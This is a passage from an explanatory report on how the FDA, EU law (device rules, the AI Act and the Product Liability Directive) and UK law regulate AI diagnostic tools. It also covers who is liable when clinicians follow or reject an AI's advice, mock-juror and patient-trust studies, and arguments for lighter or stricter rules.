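The FDA states on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. That question could become important because US states license physicians, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

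### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU device law has no exemption like the one in the Cures Act. Software that a maker intends for diagnosing patients is generally a medical device, even if a physician can check its reasoning. Most such software needs approval from an independent testing organization, called a notified body, before it can carry the CE mark and go on sale. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for medical use usually falls outside these rules, even if physicians use it.

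Prof. Valmed, the LLM-based tool tested on rheumatology cases, went through this process and received its CE mark in March 2025. The mark isn't evidence that physicians diagnose better with the tool, and the trial found no such gain. MedPage Today reports that physicians using the tool were far more confident in their diagnoses (57% on average) than their accuracy justified.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a second set of rules to those of device law. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. This covers most diagnostic AI sold for clinical use. Makers of high-risk systems must meet requirements for data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

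Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. The maker has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

A hospital that uses a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover much of what clinicians need in order to check an AI, but the Act doesn't set a minimum time for each patient.

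Most of these duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives the old and new dates.

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
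| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of the AI Act, but the European Parliament and member states rejected this in May 2026, as Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports. The Commission can instead limit particular AI Act requirements that device law already covers. A separate proposal to simplify device law has not yet become law.

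The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Diagnostic software counts as a medical device there too, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees it. Great Britain still uses rules based on older EU directives, which let manufacturers put some software on the market without an independent assessment. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare.

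### One patient, two lawsuits

Suppose the man with the torn aorta dies after receiving a blood thinner, and his family sues. In one version of the case, the physician followed wrong advice from the LLM, which diagnosed a heart attack, never mentioned dissection and recommended the drug.

A court would compare the physician with a reasonably careful physician in the same situation. If a careful physician would have measured the blood pressure in both arms and ordered a CT scan before giving the drug, the AI's advice would not excuse her for not doing so. The advice might still help her defense by showing that her mistake was understandable.

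The hospital may be liable for the physician's negligence if it employs her, and also for its own. The family's lawyers would want to know whether the hospital had tested the LLM on emergency cases, trained its staff, and allowed a use that the maker had warned against.

The maker of an AI diagnostic tool would be liable for a defective design or an inadequate warning. It would probably argue that the physician made the final decision. US courts often accept that a drug or device maker has met its duty to warn if it properly warned the physician, even if the patient never heard the warning. They have also disagreed about whether software is a product, which affects whether a patient can sue under product liability law.

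In the other version, the physician rejected correct advice. The LLM listed dissection and recommended a CT scan, but she was convinced the man was having a heart attack and gave him the drug.

The court would again compare her with a careful physician, because an AI's recommendation doesn't by itself set the standard of care. But a stored record would now show that the AI had warned her. She could reply that dismissing the warning was reasonable. If a background check raised 1,300 false alarms for each real dissection, as in the earlier calculation, a careful physician would not order a scan for every alarm. This defense would be weaker for a patient whose pain had moved to his back.

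The hospital would have to show that the warning reached her and that she had time to act on it. The maker would be in a much stronger position than in the first version, unless the warning was hard to find or the software had raised so many false alarms that users had stopped reading its warnings.

In both versions, the family would also have to prove that the mistake caused the death. If the tear would probably have killed him despite a prompt scan and surgery, they could lose even though the physician was careless.

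### What mock jurors decided

In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues tested how people might judge such cases. About 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or lung cancer and whose patient suffered serious harm. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
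| Found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly if the AI had been right. An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little protection, since the differences between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Participants were more lenient when they also learned how often the AI was wrong. Knowing a tool's error rate could therefore help a hospital's physicians in court as well as in the clinic.

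The experiment didn't include a radiologist who harmed a patient by acting on an AI's false alarm. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, tested a more similar situation. About 2,000 US adults judged a physician whose decision to follow or reject an AI's advice on a drug dose had turned out badly. Following advice to give the standard treatment protected the physician, but rejecting advice to give an unusual treatment didn't provide similar protection.

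These participants read short summaries online, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and have to agree on a verdict. But if real jurors react similarly, a radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to act on whatever the AI flags. This would prevent some missed cancers but also lead to more unnecessary scans and biopsies.

No court appears to have published a decision yet on whether a clinician was negligent for following or rejecting a diagnostic AI's advice, but courts have dealt with injuries involving simpler medical software. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a US appeals court revived a lawsuit over the design of a hospital's ordering system, which the plaintiffs blamed for gaps in monitoring that left a patient with brain damage. The case shows that a software maker can face a lawsuit even when a physician entered the order, but it doesn't settle who is responsible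 for an AI's diagnosis.

Makers' liability is changing faster in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Patients still have to prove that a defect caused their injury, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. These rules would help a family that can't examine an LLM's inner workings. The directive doesn't change the standard by which courts judge physicians.

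### What patients must be told

No general US rule requires physicians to tell patients about every use of AI, but some states require disclosure in certain cases. A 2025 Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. When generative AI writes a message about a patient's health, California requires a notice on the message unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. Under that law, a physician who consults an LLM and then explains the diagnosis herself would not have to mention the LLM.

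The AI Act will require hospitals to inform people about high-risk AI only for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. Most other diagnostic tools fall outside this duty because they are classed as high-risk for being medical devices, not for a listed use. Ordinary consent law, in the EU and elsewhere, requires physicians to explain a treatment's important risks and alternatives. Whether they must also disclose the use of AI is largely untested.

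Disclosure may affect how much patients trust their physician, and the effect seems to depend on what the AI does. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, by Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, reports two experiments from 2026 in which members of the public in Germany imagined themselves as patients in four eye consultations, including a routine screening and an emergency.

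In the first experiment, 489 participants read about a physician who had no AI, an AI that highlighted features in images of the retina, or an AI that also suggested a diagnosis. They rated their reactions from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | AI highlights features | AI also suggests a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the medical decision | 5.37 | 5.00 |
| Trustworthiness of the provider | 5.40 | 4.93 |
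| Feeling that the decision neglected their individual situation | 2.93 | 3.24 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 5.62 | 5.42 |

Participants trusted the decision less when the AI suggested a diagnosis, but they were not significantly less willing to follow the advice. Even the significant differences were less than half a point.

The second experiment, with 570 participants, also varied when the physician saw the AI's output. A diagnosis suggested by the AI reduced trust when the physician looked at the images and the AI's output together, but made no clear difference when the physician had first assessed the images without the AI. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion could bias the physician.

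This is another argument for consulting the AI second, besides keeping the physician's first assessment independent. But the experiments measured how people felt about imagined visits, not whether their trust was justified. A patient may feel reassured that the physician looked first, even if the physician then accepts a wrong suggestion from the AI.

### Lighter or stricter rules

The case for lighter rules is that delay and cost can harm patients too. If a tool would prevent missed diagnoses, clinicians will miss some that it would have caught while it waits for approval. In the EU, an official evaluation found that device law had caused unnecessary costs and delayed patients' access to devices (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices simplifying the rules*). Makers there will also have to comply with both device law and the AI Act.

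The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns the FDA that poorly designed rules could discourage investment and leave US companies behind foreign competitors. The Chamber has an interest in the outcome because it represents device makers and AI developers, but it acknowledges that rules can be too loose as well as too strict.

Strict rules for medical tools could also backfire if they apply only to tools whose makers declare a medical purpose. Physicians who can't get a tested diagnostic LLM may turn to a general chatbot that no regulator has reviewed for medical use.

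Supporters of stricter rules point to the risk of untested software. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA was sometimes too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They note that risk scores and suggested diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. They also find it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

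A physician can check whether a software recommendation fits one patient, but this doesn't show how often the software misses the disease. Finding out how many cases Epic's original sepsis score missed required testing it on thousands of patients. The exemption for software with a reviewable basis removes the FDA's power to require such a test before the software goes on sale.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups are urging the FDA to hold makers responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Providers would benefit by facing fewer claims, but the argument is sound for errors that only large-scale testing can reveal. It is less convincing for errors that come from a hospital's own records or choice of threshold.

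The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested such a trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. For this monitoring to work, the maker would also have to find out what happened to patients, including those the software wrongly cleared. Otherwise a missed aortic dissection might never appear in the maker's data as an error.
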